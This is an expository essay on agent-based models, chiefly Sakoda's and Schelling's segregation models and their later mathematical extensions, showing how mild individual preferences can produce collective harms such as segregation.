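# Agent-based models in which mild individual preferences produce collective harm

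## What agent-based models are and what counts as a collective harm

An agent-based model is a simulation that gives each of many agents a rule of behaviour and computes what the population does when they interact. The agents may represent households, traders, voters or, in ecology, trees. Researchers build these models to find out how members of a population, each reacting to those around it, could produce a pattern in the whole. In one family of these models, the rules are moderate and often reasonable, but the population ends in an extreme state that few or none of its members wanted.

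### The parts of a model

The earliest such model of social life seems to be one that James Sakoda, a social psychologist, included in an appendix to his 1949 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley. *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* (Hegselmann, 2017) reproduces its rules. Six red and six black checkers start at random positions on a six-by-six board. The checkers are the agents, and each has a state, which is whatever the modeller records about it. Here the state consists of the checker's colour, which never changes, and its square, which can. A checker can move one square at a time, either towards nearby checkers of its own colour or away from checkers of the other colour. It stays where it is if it would gain nothing by moving. The checkers are numbered and take turns in a set order, first the reds, then the blacks, then the reds again.

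A run is one execution of the model, from a starting arrangement until nothing moves any more or the modeller stops it. Because the start is usually random, a single run proves little, so modellers normally do many and look for results that recur. When Sakoda let approach and withdrawal alternate, each colour clustered together, with a considerable gap between the two colours. Sakoda took this as a crude picture of how factions, ghettos and delinquent gangs form, and pointed out that it happened without leaders, organisation or communication.

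Sakoda did all this by hand, so a simulation does not need a computer. A checker has no wishes, so "the agent prefers X" is shorthand for "the rule moves the agent unless X holds".

A modeller has to run the model even when the rule is known, because the rule fixes only what one agent does in given surroundings, and those surroundings consist of other agents, so every move changes them. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling describes two effects of discontented agents relocating. Some contented agents become discontented, because similar neighbours have left or different ones have arrived, and some discontented agents become content without moving. Who moves in the second round therefore depends on who went where in the first. Schelling tried different orders of moves and found that the order made a great difference to the particular arrangement at the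 end but little to its general character. A modeller cannot assume such a result in advance. Hegselmann complains, for instance, that a popular software version of Schelling's model sends discontented agents to a random empty square, where Schelling sent them to the nearest satisfactory one, and that nobody should assume the two rules lead to similar results.

Reasoning backwards from the outcome to the rule is no safer. In a fuller version of 1971, on an eight-by-eight board, Sakoda gave every checker an attitude *V* towards its own group and another towards the other group, usually +1, 0 or −1. On its turn a checker compared the squares within reach and took the one with the highest value of

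*f* = Σ *V* / *D*^(1/*w*)

where the sum runs over all the other checkers on the board, *D* is the square of the straight-line distance to each, and *w* is a weight that Sakoda set at 4. With that weight, influence falls with the square root of distance, so a checker four squares away counts half as much as one next door. In one setting the checkers disliked the other group and were indifferent to their own. In another they disliked the other group and liked their own. The two settings took different routes to about the same final pattern, and someone who saw only the last board could not have told which attitudes lay behind it.

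### Externality, feedback, equilibrium and tipping point

Four terms recur in the analysis of these models. An externality is an effect of one agent's choice on others that the agent does not take into account. Zeckhauser, in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, retells an everyday case of Schelling's: each driver slows almost imperceptibly to look at something beside the road, and the result is a massive traffic jam. (Schelling's own definition is wider. In Schelling (1973), *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, an externality is present whenever one person cares about another's choice or needs to know it, as when two people meet on a path and must pass on the left or the right.)

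Feedback occurs when the results of earlier choices change later ones. Positive feedback enlarges a difference. For example, professors hear about vacant houses from other professors, so a street where a few professors live attracts more. Negative feedback shrinks a difference, as when drivers crowd onto a fast new road until it is no faster than the old ones.

An equilibrium is a state in which no agent has a reason to change, given what the others are doing. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching sides alone. An equilibrium can also be inefficient: Schelling lists typewriter keyboards and screw pitches among the arrangements that persist despite their inefficiency until somebody organises a concerted change.

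A tipping point is a value beyond which a small further change moves the whole population to a different state. A weekly volleyball game can survive the loss of a player or two, but one more absence leaves too few for a decent match, and the rest stop coming. The political scientist Morton Grodzins applied the term to American neighbourhoods that white residents left en masse once the share of black families passed some level, which commentators came to accept as 20 per cent. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, a memorandum for the think tank RAND, found no reason why an important break had to come at 20 per cent. Whether and where a population tips depends on the distribution of its members' tolerances.

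### What makes a preference mild

"Mild" has two meanings in this literature. A preference may be mild because it requires little, which is how Hegselmann uses the word for Schelling's best-known model, where agents want only to avoid being a minority among their neighbours. It may also be mild because little depends on it, as with the drivers who each barely slow down.

The useful test is whether a moderate outcome would also have satisfied the agents. People who want half their neighbours to be like themselves could live contentedly on a street where the two groups alternate house by house, so if they end up in separate districts, their preferences did not require it.

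Some demands sound modest but fail this test. In one of Schelling's examples, whites want to be at least three-quarters of a neighbourhood and blacks want to be at least one-third. These shares add up to thirteen-twelfths, so no mixture can satisfy both groups, and the demands alone imply separation. If the demands fall to two-thirds and one-fifth, any black share between 20 and about 33 per cent satisfies both groups. The puzzling cases are like the second one, in which a moderate state would suit everyone but the population doesn't reach it or can't maintain it.

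A mild preference is not necessarily innocent. Schelling's agents classify their neighbours by colour, and a reader may object to that however weak the preference is.

### Three senses of collective harm

Writers on these models call an outcome harmful on three different grounds, and often slide from one to another.

Sometimes they mean that nobody intended it. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, a short article that shares its title with the memorandum, gives the example of depressions, which come about through decisions to save, although no saver wants incomes to fall generally. But many unintended results are harmless or good. Schelling allows in the same article that an "unseen hand" may sort people in a way that no one foresaw and that satisfies their preferences efficiently. A tall woman who marries a short man does not mean to mix the population's genes, and the mixing harms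 nobody. The absence of intention shows that results differ from motives, which is a reason to build a model, but it does not by itself make a result harmful.

In a stricter sense, an outcome is a collective harm if everyone prefers another outcome that was attainable. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-inferior. Schelling's example is ice hockey around 1970. After a Boston player, Teddy Green, suffered a brain injury from a stick, another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he went without one because the other players did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. The players knew which outcome was better, but none of them could bring it about alone.

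A better outcome may therefore be attainable for a group but not for any individual acting alone. Suppose each of ten neighbours can give up something worth 3 to provide a benefit of 1 to each of the other nine. If nobody does, everyone stands at 0. A lone volunteer ends at −3, four volunteers break even, five gain 1 each, and all ten would gain 6 each. However many volunteer, any one of them would be better off by 3 if they dropped out. Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by giving something up even if nobody else does. Here *k* is five, so any five neighbours who can bind themselves to volunteer can do better than 0. When someone says that a population could have done better, it is fair to ask who would have had to act together, and by what means.

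The third ground is an outside standard: fairness, civil rights, public health, or the sum of everyone's welfare. The sum of welfare belongs here because an observer must weigh one person's loss against another's gain, though it may look like the agents' own verdict. Schelling notes that a case of rubella can be a welcome relief, a nuisance or a horror, depending on who has it, and that hardly anybody cares directly about the total.

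In practice, one of these three grounds can hold without the others. A feud leaves two families worse off than a truce would, even though each intends to hurt the other. A price war is worse for all the sellers than high prices but benefits their customers, so whether "everyone" loses depends on who belongs to the population. If every resident of a divided town is content, the division is not a harm by the residents' own rankings, but a critic may still condemn it for its effects on schooling or equal citizenship. If those residents would have preferred some mixture and only refused to be outnumbered, the same division is also a harm by their own rankings. Only the second and third grounds amount to collective harm proper, and the sections below specify which one is meant.

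### Sakoda and Schelling

Sakoda's checkerboard model grew out of his time in the prison camps where the United States government held the Japanese Americans of the West Coast during the Second World War. According to Hegselmann, Sakoda was in the camps at Tule Lake and Minidoka from 1942 to 1945 and worked there as a paid observer for a Berkeley research project, a job he revealed only to some friends because inmates feared informers. The dissertation traces how administrators, inmate leaders and residents at Minidoka reacted to one another. Sakoda wanted a way to picture such a process, but the existing tools were poor. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, for example, had needed five diagrams to show a husband and wife interacting over two periods. Sakoda got the idea of building a game with the attributes of social behaviour from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's new theory of games. The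 appendix stayed in the university library, and Sakoda published the computerised version only in 1971, in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*.

Schelling's article appeared in the second issue. He was by then a Harvard economist and a well-known strategist of nuclear deterrence. He had started on the problem during a flight when he had nothing to read. At home he continued, using his son's coin collection, and the economist Herbert Scarf suggested using a checkerboard with some squares left empty. The RAND memorandum of May 1969 was the first full account, and the 1971 article is nearly identical to it. Neither Schelling nor Sakoda could have been expected to find the other's early work. Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is, with qualifications, a special case of Sakoda's.

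Schelling's paper has been cited far more often than Sakoda's. Sakoda's received two citations in its first ten years and had 198 by 2016. By then Schelling's had 3,440, and his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, which retells the model, had another 6,440. Schelling received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2005. Sakoda died the same year, and the only obituary Hegselmann could find was from the British Origami Society, which honoured him as a gifted paper-folder.

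Schelling's model became better known than Sakoda's largely for practical reasons. Anyone with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper could try Schelling's model in ten minutes and watch the pattern form. Sakoda's 1971 version required a sum over the whole board for every square a checker might move to. This took hours by hand or else required a computer, and the one Sakoda used had no screen. Schelling also kept publishing the idea, which addressed a subject central to American politics, while Sakoda put most of his effort into a programming language for social scientists. When cheap computers with screens arrived in the 1980s, newcomers programmed Schelling's model because it was the one they had read about.

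Hegselmann also points to what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, the tendency of eminent scientists to get more than their share of credit. This probably contributed, but it cannot be the full explanation, because most of the credit for Schelling's separate model of tipping went to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who had openly acknowledged his debt to Schelling.

Researchers now cite these models in discussions of AI because companies are deploying large numbers of AI agents that interact with one another. Even if each agent behaves acceptably when tested alone, the group may do something those tests would not reveal.

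## How people who want half their neighbours alike end up segregated

### Seventy people in a row

The simplest model in Schelling's 1971 article has no board, only a row of symbols. Schelling took a column of random digits and wrote a star for each odd digit and a zero for each even one, which happened to give 35 of each. The symbols stand for people living along a road. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own kind. (People near an end have fewer neighbours and want half of those.)

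Discontented people take turns moving, from left to right along the row. Each goes to the nearest point where half their neighbours would be like them, without trying to predict what others will do. They move in between two people, and the row closes the gap they left. Anyone who has become content by their turn stays put, and anyone who has become discontented in the meantime waits for the next round.

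At the start 26 people are discontented, 12 stars and 14 zeros. These are the first sixteen places in the row, before and after the first four moves:

```
Before:  0*000**0*00**00*
After:   000000****0**00*
```

The star in second place moves first, because only one of its five neighbours is a star. It passes six people and settles between the eighth and the ninth, where it has two stars on each side. The stars that began in sixth and seventh place follow and settle just to its right. Then the zero in tenth place moves left past four stars and joins the zeros at the end of the row.

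The zero in eleventh place has not moved. It was content at the start, with four zeros among its eight neighbours. Two of them were on its left, in eighth and tenth place. Arriving stars pushed one of these out of range and the other moved away, which left it with two. By the end of the round all eight of its neighbours are stars, and it is one of eight people who have become discontented since the start. The star in twelfth place, by contrast, began with three stars among its neighbours. The arrivals raised this to five, so it no longer needed to move when its turn came.

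Once the eight have moved, everybody is content. The row now has six clusters, of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 people. Each person's neighbours, added up over the whole row, total 540, of whom 440, or 81.5 per cent, are of the person's own kind. Thirty of the 70 people have no neighbour of the other kind, which is a loss to any who would have liked some variety.

Alternating groups of five would satisfy everyone's demand for half, but the groups that form average about twelve. Other random rows gave Schelling between five and eight clusters, most often six. *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012) proved that when people on a ring swap places, segregation stays local and does not grow in proportion to the population.

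### Why the mixed row is out of reach

A strictly alternating row would also have satisfied everyone here, giving each person exactly four like neighbours, and so would a row of alternating pairs. But the rule doesn't lead people towards either arrangement. A mover looks only for the nearest acceptable place, and each arrival makes that place more attractive to the mover's own group and less attractive to the other.

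Even a population that started in the alternating row could easily lose that pattern, because everyone in it has only just enough like neighbours. If one zero leaves and the row closes up, the two nearest zeros on each side have three like neighbours out of eight, so four people now want to move. A cluster can lose a member without setting off further moves. If a zero leaves the middle of a cluster of twelve, the other zeros close the gap and nobody becomes discontented.

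When Schelling shortened the neighbourhood to three people on either side, he found only one pattern, apart from clusters of four or more, that gives everyone half their neighbours alike: two zeros, a star, a zero, two stars, a zero and a star, repeated. This pattern lasts only if the row is endless or forms a closed loop. If the row has ends, the people there are discontented, and their moves break the whole pattern up into clusters.

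### The checkerboard

Deciding who should shift to make room for a newcomer is harder in two dimensions, so Schelling used fixed squares and left some empty. The board has 13 rows and 16 columns, and 138 of its 208 squares hold a counter, either a star or a zero. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight surrounding squares, and it is content if at least half of them are the same kind as itself. A discontented counter moves to the nearest empty square that meets this demand, with distance measured as the number of squares crossed horizontally and vertically. Hegselmann points out that the rule does not cover ties or the case where no satisfactory square exists, and suggests that in the latter case the counter should stay where it is.

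At the start, 43 counters are discontented, 25 of them stars and 18 zeros. On average, 53 per cent of a zero's neighbours are zeros and 46 per cent of a star's are stars, which is about the half that each counter requires. But the random layout distributes like neighbours unevenly, so some counters have too few.

Schelling then moved the discontented counters, working from the centre outwards, until none was discontented. By the end, five-sixths of the zeros' neighbours were zeros, and four-fifths of the stars' neighbours were stars. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind rose from 13 to 54, about 40 per cent of the population. When he began again from the same starting arrangement but worked down from the upper left corner, two-thirds of the counters ended up with no neighbour of the other kind.

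Segregation rises steeply as the share of like neighbours that both groups demand increases from about 35 to 50 per cent. If both ask for about a third of their neighbours to be like them, like neighbours end up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, and the board looks barely segregated. If they ask for half, the ratio is four to one or more. Schelling gives three reasons for the steep rise. A higher demand makes more counters discontented at the start. It also sends each mover to a place with more of its own kind, where it becomes a like neighbour to more of them. And each move makes more of the previously content counters discontented.

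A group that is more demanding about its neighbours does not end up much more separate than the other group, because separation is mutual. Whenever a white person has a black neighbour, that black person has a white neighbour. In one trial with two groups of nearly equal size, called stars and zeros, the stars demanded almost twice as much as the zeros, yet they finished with 2.5 like neighbours to each unlike one, compared with 2 for the zeros. The groups differed more in how tightly they packed together. About 17 per cent of the stars' territory was empty, compared with 37 per cent of the zeros' territory.

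Schelling got all of these results from a few boards he worked by hand. He called his samples too small for serious generalisation and offered the comparisons as hypotheses.

### Neighbourhood size, small minorities and limits on travel

Neighbourhood size had different effects in the two models. In the row, reducing it from four people on either side to three produced smaller clusters, of seven or eight people on average, but the average neighbourhood was still 75 to 80 per cent alike. On the board, having people count neighbours over a wider area weakened the tendency to segregate, at least when demands were moderate and the groups nearly equal. Schelling doubted that this would hold for less tolerant people or very unequal groups.

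As a minority's share of the population shrinks, its clusters get larger. Schelling removed 17 of the 35 zeros from the first row by rolling a die, which left 18 zeros among 35 stars. Every zero was then discontented, and after one round all 18 formed a single block.

The explanation lies in the places that a discontented zero can move to. It needs a spot where at least four of eight neighbours are already zeros, and in a random row such spots become scarce much faster than zeros do. If the two groups are equal, a given spot qualifies with a probability of about 64 per cent. For a minority of 20 per cent the probability is 5.6 per cent, and for one of 10 per cent it is only 0.5 per cent. So when the minority halves from 20 to 10 per cent, its possible gathering points fall by a factor of eleven, and far more people converge on each. Schelling estimated that the average cluster of a 10 per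 cent minority would contain upwards of 100 people, provided the row was long enough to have any gathering points at all. (A later mathematical treatment, by Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2015), in *Minority population in the one-dimensional Schelling model of segregation*, also found behaviour in sharp contrast with the case of equal numbers.)

The same thing happens on the board even when members of the minority want only a few neighbours like themselves. Suppose newcomers enter an area one at a time. The first has nobody to join, the second can only join the first, and the third joins those two, so they all end up living together, however little company they want. Schelling tried this with 15 zeros among stars that outnumbered them five to one. Each zero wanted only two others among the 24 surrounding squares. The stars objected if zeros made up more than a third of that area, and at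 the start only one star was dissatisfied. After the moves, almost three-quarters of a zero's immediate neighbours were zeros.

In Schelling's row, limits on travel helped such a minority in the same way that an agreement to meet halfway would have. He forbade people to move beyond a certain distance and let those who could not find four like neighbours within range settle for three. Spots with three are much more common, about 3.8 per cent of the total for a 10 per cent minority. Others in the same position soon joined the people who stopped at these spots, so everyone ended with at least half their neighbours alike and travelled less than they would have without the limit.

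In Hanneman and Martinez's (2005) model, described in *Spatial Dynamics of Human Populations*, discontented agents could move only to an adjacent empty square. With four-fifths of the squares occupied, most runs of 1,000 steps brought little improvement, and some left more agents discontented than before. But on a half-empty board that ran for up to 60,000 steps, the same kind of local movement produced stable and substantial segregation. Limiting agents to short moves may therefore only slow segregation rather than prevent it, unless the board is so full that agents cannot get past one another.

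### A neighbourhood with a boundary

On the row and the board, each person has their own neighbourhood, centred on themselves. In Schelling's bounded-neighbourhood model, everyone agrees on the boundary, and a person is either inside or outside. The area could equally be a club, a school or a workplace. Everybody would like to be in it, but each person has a limit on the ratio of the other colour to their own that they will accept. People leave if the ratio exceeds their limit, starting with the least tolerant. Outsiders who accept the ratio come in, the most tolerant first.

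Suppose there are 100 whites, whose limits run evenly from two blacks per white down to none. If the *W* most tolerant whites are in the area, the least tolerant of them has a limit of 2 − *W*/50. The largest number of blacks that all of them will accept is therefore

*W* × (2 − *W*/50)

This gives 37.5 blacks for 25 whites, 50 for 50 whites, and 37.5 again for 75 whites. The number rises at first because adding whites makes the ratio more favourable, then falls because the additional whites are less tolerant.

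A teaching chapter, *Residential Segregation* (2009), turns the model into equations and uses them to work out how many whites remain in an area when the number of blacks is fixed. With 25 blacks, about 85 whites remain. With 35 blacks, about 77 remain, and with 50 blacks, 50. Up to this point, each black arrival makes at most a few whites leave. But no number of whites will accept 51 blacks, so the area has reached a tipping point where one more arrival makes all the remaining whites leave.

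Now let the blacks react too. Suppose there are 50 of them, with the same spread of limits. By the same reasoning, *B* blacks accept at most *B* × (2 − *B*/25) whites. This is highest at *B* = 25, when they accept exactly 25 whites. A mixture of 25 blacks and 25 whites therefore satisfies everyone in it. Unfortunately it also appeals to people outside. The next most tolerant white would accept 1.48 blacks per white and would find only 0.96, so that person moves in. Here is what the blacks then face, even if no further whites arrive:

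| Blacks still present | Whites per black that the least tolerant of them accepts | Actual whites per black, with 26 whites |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 23 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 2.60 |

The twenty-fifth black resident leaves because the ratio of whites to blacks is slightly too high. This raises the ratio for the other 24, and the least tolerant of them leaves too. Each departure leaves a more tolerant group, but the ratio rises faster than their tolerance, and eventually all of them leave. Meanwhile, the area becomes more attractive to whites, who fill it. This happens even though none of the original residents wanted to break up the mixture and the white newcomer liked it enough to join.

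A difference of one person at the start can decide which colour takes over. In the chapter's calculations, an area that starts with 5 whites and 8 blacks becomes all black, while one that starts with 5 whites and 7 blacks becomes all white. Entries and departures balance at one mixture, about 22 whites and 34 blacks, but this balance is unstable.

More tolerance can make a mixture stable. If there are 100 people of each colour and their limits run up to five to one instead of two to one, a mixture of 80 and 80 is stable. But if the number of blacks is then halved to 50, the stable mixture disappears, because so many tolerant whites want to come in that they overwhelm the blacks. Less tolerance can also help. In the short article of 1969, Schelling starts from 100 people of each colour with limits up to two to one, where no mixture is stable. He then makes the least tolerant 60 per cent of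 each colour refuse any contact with the other. The remaining 40 whites and 40 blacks form a stable mixture, since nobody outside is willing to join and upset the balance. A quota that kept the same people out would have the same effect.

People in the model respond only to the current ratio. Real residents may also act on what they expect, and Schelling cites A. J. Mayer's 1960 account of Russell Woods, a neighbourhood of about 700 houses. The sale of a third house there to a black family in 1955 convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. A year later black families had bought 40 houses, and within another two years the black share had passed half. Such beliefs can lead people to leave long before the ratio reaches anyone's limit, though Schelling adds that people have a reason to leave early only if they would lose something by leaving late, for example because the price of their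 house would fall.

### Why segregation lasts

The first black household to move into an all-white area would be in the smallest possible minority. If black households have any limit on how small a minority they are willing to be, none will move in alone, and the same holds for white households and an all-black area. In Schelling's words, "somebody has to move first and nobody will." Complete segregation is therefore an equilibrium even if members of both groups would be content in a mixed area.

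In the example with a stable mixture of 80 from each group, an area occupied by only one group would reach that mixture only if more than a quarter of the other group entered together. If fewer entered, they would leave again.

The clusters in the row also persist when everyone wants two or three neighbours of the other kind but still refuses to be outnumbered. People deep inside a cluster move towards its edge, where they can have such neighbours, but they do not cross it. Their moves leave others further from the edge, and those people move in turn, so people keep moving within each cluster.

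### What a segregated pattern reveals about motives

Schelling drew a warning from these results: "Inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns." As with Sakoda's boards, the final pattern does not show which rule produced it. On one of Schelling's boards, the counters did not object to any number of unlike neighbours. Each wanted three of its own kind on the eight surrounding squares and treated an unlike neighbour exactly as it treated an empty square. Yet they ended up about as segregated as the counters that demanded half their neighbours alike. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours were alike, and 38 per cent of the counters had no unlike neighbour.

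The bounded neighbourhood allows an even wider range of motives. Schelling devised it for people who tolerate the other colour up to a limit, then realised that it works unchanged for people who prefer a mixed area. Their limit is the ratio at which being heavily outnumbered outweighs their liking for the mixture. The curves are the same and so are the results, including the complete departure of one colour.

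The final pattern does reflect people's preferences when they reject too many like neighbours as well as too few. Schelling tried a rule under which a counter with eight neighbours needed at least three and at most six of its own kind. The board took many more moves to settle. The smaller group formed lines, which let more of the majority have contact with it, and empty patches opened up inside areas that one kind had filled. The result was as far from random as a segregated board but looked quite different. According to Hegselmann, Schelling complained in 2006 that he had never seen anyone refer to his results on preferences for neighbours of the opposite type.

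Both mild and strong preferences can segregate a city, so segregation alone does not show whether residents want it. Schelling also deliberately left out two other causes, organised discrimination (legal or illegal) and the sorting of people by income. He said he was not claiming that either mattered less than individual choice, and that individual choice might rank third among them as a social concern.

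## When mild preferences segregate a population and who loses by it

Once the counters on Schelling's board stop moving, all of them are satisfied, so none has lost anything by its own ranking. Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2009), in *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, trace this to how Schelling scored satisfaction. A counter that requires half its neighbours to be of its own kind is just as satisfied when all of them are. Because the counters are indifferent between mixed and segregated neighbourhoods, the appearance of segregation is less surprising than it looks. To test whether mild preferences can leave people worse off, a modeller has to make agents less satisfied in segregated neighbourhoods than in mixed ones.

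### People who like an even mix best

Later modellers gave their agents a satisfaction function with a peak. If *s* is the share of an agent's neighbours who are of its own colour, its satisfaction is

*u*(*s*) = 2*s* when *s* is at most ½

*u*(*s*) = *m* + 2(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*) when *s* is above ½

where *m* is a number between 0 and 1. Satisfaction rises from 0, with no like neighbours, to 1 at an even mix, then falls to *m* when all the neighbours are alike. If *m* is 0.5, people like an even mix best but would rather live wholly among their own kind than be heavily outnumbered. According to Grauwin and colleagues, the economists Zhang (2004) and Pancs and Vriend (2007) found that such agents can still end up completely segregated, even with equal numbers of each colour, as long as *m* is above zero. Pancs and Vriend worked largely with simulations, while Zhang found a proof.

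Zhang's proof depends on rare random moves, which the economist Peyton Young had already used in a model of people on a ring. In Zhang's model the city is full, so people move by trading places. Two randomly chosen people of opposite colours compare their combined satisfaction before and after a possible trade. They very probably trade if it would raise their combined satisfaction, but only rarely if it would lower it, and the larger the loss, the less likely the trade. These bad trades stand for mistakes or reasons the model leaves out.

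Suppose that everyone has eight neighbours and *m* is 0.5. A white person with three white neighbours and a black person with three black neighbours each have a satisfaction of 0.75, or 1.5 together. If they trade places, the white person gets the black person's five white neighbours, and the black person gets the white person's five black ones. Each then has a satisfaction of 0.875, or 1.75 together. The pair gains because having one like neighbour too many lowers satisfaction less than having one too few.

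For any pair whose shares of like neighbours are *s* and *t*, a trade changes their combined satisfaction by 2*m*(1 − *s* − *t*) and the number of neighbouring pairs of the same colour in the whole city by 16(1 − *s* − *t*). These changes always have the same sign, so every trade that raises the pair's combined satisfaction makes the city more segregated. Segregation falls only when a pair mistakenly makes a trade that lowers their combined satisfaction.

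In the long run, the share of time the city spends in an arrangement falls exponentially with its number of unlike neighbouring pairs. As mistakes become rarer, the city therefore spends nearly all its time in the arrangements with the fewest such pairs, which are two solid blocks with the shortest possible boundary. Almost everyone there has a satisfaction of 0.5. In a chequerboard pattern everyone would have exactly four like neighbours and a satisfaction of 1, but that pattern does not last. Trades within it don't make the pair less satisfied, so they happen freely, and each leaves some neighbours with only three of their own kind and ready for a trade like the one above. Since everybody would prefer the chequerboard to the two blocks, the outcome is a collective harm by the residents' own rankings.

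Grauwin and colleagues object that Zhang's rule drops Schelling's assumption that people move for their own benefit. In the example, if the black person had started with four black neighbours, the trade would still have raised the pair's total, but the black person would have fallen from 1 to 0.875.

The two solid blocks may be the correct long-run prediction and still never appear in any period that matters. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals*, cite an observation by Mobius and Rosenblat that Young's and Zhang's cities soon become moderately segregated and then stay that way for an exponentially large number of steps. This state is metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time even though the agents' preferences favour another. In a related model by Bhakta, Miracle and Randall, however, a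 city quickly becomes well mixed if agents make mistakes often enough.

### What selfish moves maximise

Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, found a way to calculate the outcome while keeping every move selfish. Their city has many blocks of *H* flats each. At first, all agents are of one kind and care about how full their block is. Their satisfaction function is the peaked one above, with the block's density *ρ* (the share of its flats that are occupied) in place of *s*, so everyone likes a half-full block best.

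The city's total satisfaction is *U* = *H* Σ *ρ* *u*(*ρ*), summed over the blocks. Selfish moves do not maximise *U*. They maximise

*L* = *H* Σ ∫ *u*(*x*) d*x*

where the integral for each block runs from 0 to its density *ρ*. To see what *L* measures, imagine filling a block one resident at a time and writing down how satisfied each newcomer is on arrival. *L* is the sum of these entries over all blocks. When somebody moves, the latest entry for the old block disappears and a new one appears for the new block, so *L* changes by exactly what the mover gains. But nobody revises the earlier entries, so *L* omits what each arrival does to the people already living there. That omission is the externality.

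Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018), in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, use the case in which *m* is 0 and the city is 40 per cent full. There is then room to leave some blocks empty and fill the others to any level:

| Density of the occupied blocks | Satisfaction of each resident | *L* per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.800 | 0.567 |
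| 71% | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| 80% | 0.400 | 0.575 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Selfish movers settle at a density of 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, where *L* is highest. Their satisfaction there is 0.586, although another arrangement would give everyone 1.

Half-full blocks are unstable because departures encourage more departures. Suppose every block has 100 flats and 50 residents, and *m* is 0.5. By chance, ten people leave one block and scatter over the rest of the city. The 40 who remain have a satisfaction of 0.8, but moving to a block with 50 residents would raise it to 0.99, so they want to leave too. Each departure lowers the satisfaction of those still there, and the block eventually empties. In a simulation with 36 such blocks, 16 ended up empty and the other 20 were about 90 per cent full, which gave their residents a satisfaction of about 0.6.

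Grauwin and colleagues then added a second colour to this crowding model and let each agent care only about the density of its own colour in its block. Selfish moves filled each block with a single colour. Simulations gave the same result when each agent considered the 108 cells nearest to it instead of a fixed block.

### Consideration for others

The same model shows how much consideration for others would be enough to prevent the loss. Suppose each mover gives a weight *α* to the move's effect on everyone else's satisfaction. At *α* = 0 people are selfish, and at *α* = 1 they count others' losses as fully as their own, as they would if a tax charged them for all the harm they did. Grauwin and colleagues found that less than the full tax can be enough. In a half-full city, the best outcome appears as soon as *α* reaches 1/(3 − 2*m*), which is one-third when *m* is 0 and one-half when *m*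 is 0.5.

A smaller tax may achieve nothing. When *m* is above 2/3, so that people hardly mind a full block, average satisfaction does not change until *α* reaches (3*m* − 2)/(6 − 5*m*). For *m* = 0.8, this threshold is 0.2, and the best outcome requires an *α* of about 0.71. Voting is an alternative to a tax. In *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, Grauwin and colleagues gave an agent's closest neighbours a vote on moves and found that even a little such coordination could break up segregation.

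Jensen and colleagues asked what happens if most people are entirely selfish and a few are altruists, who move only when doing so increases the city's total satisfaction. In a small city of 36 blocks with 225 flats each, 40 per cent full, about 113 altruists among 3,240 people are enough to raise average satisfaction from 0.586 to 1.

The selfish majority first moves into crowded blocks, as before. The altruists leave those blocks, because each departure makes many former neighbours better off, and they gather in one thinly occupied block. Once that block is about 30 per cent full, it offers a satisfaction of 0.6, slightly more than the crowded ones, and selfish people begin to move in. When it passes half full, the altruists leave for another thinly occupied block and the process repeats. Each round draws people out of the crowded blocks, until they are all half full.

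There must be enough altruists to half-fill one block, which takes *H*/2 of them in a city of any size. The share of the population they need to make up is 1/(2*ρ*₀*Q*) for a city of *Q* blocks and overall density *ρ*₀, so it shrinks towards zero as the city grows. With fewer than about 65 altruists in the example, their block never becomes attractive and nothing changes.

This result depends on how the city is laid out. Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020), in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*, connected the blocks in a star, with one block at the centre. A population of only selfish agents then reached the best possible average, and adding altruists steadily lowered it. Jensen and colleagues also warn against applying their model to real places, because real people anticipate what others will do and disagree about which outcome is best.

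### How large the clusters get

Mathematicians have proved that mild preferences need not split a whole city in two, contrary to a popular summary of Schelling's work. The proofs apply to very large populations whose members make no mistakes.

In *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*, Brandt, Immorlica, Kamath and Kleinberg studied a ring where each person looks at *w* neighbours on either side and wants at least half of them to be the same colour as themselves. Unhappy people of opposite colours swap places until no more swaps are possible. The average cluster length is then at most of the order of *w*², a bound that does not depend on the size of the ring. The chance that a person ends up in a cluster longer than *λw*² is at most *c*^*λ*, for some constant *c* below 1, so much longer clusters are very unlikely. Immorlica and colleagues cite a later proof, unpublished at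 the time, that the average is only of the order of *w*.

The proof uses "firewalls", which are rows of *w* + 1 people of the same colour. Each person in a firewall has enough like neighbours within the row that they never move, whatever happens outside it. Firewalls of both colours are likely to form fairly close to any given person, on either side. A white cluster cannot grow past a black firewall, which limits the cluster's length.

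Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013) proved in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* that demanding less than half can produce larger clusters, contrary to what one might expect. If everyone demands a share between about 0.3531 and one-half, cluster length grows exponentially with *w*, and lower demands within that range make clusters longer. Below that range, lower demands do lead to smaller clusters, and almost nobody moves.

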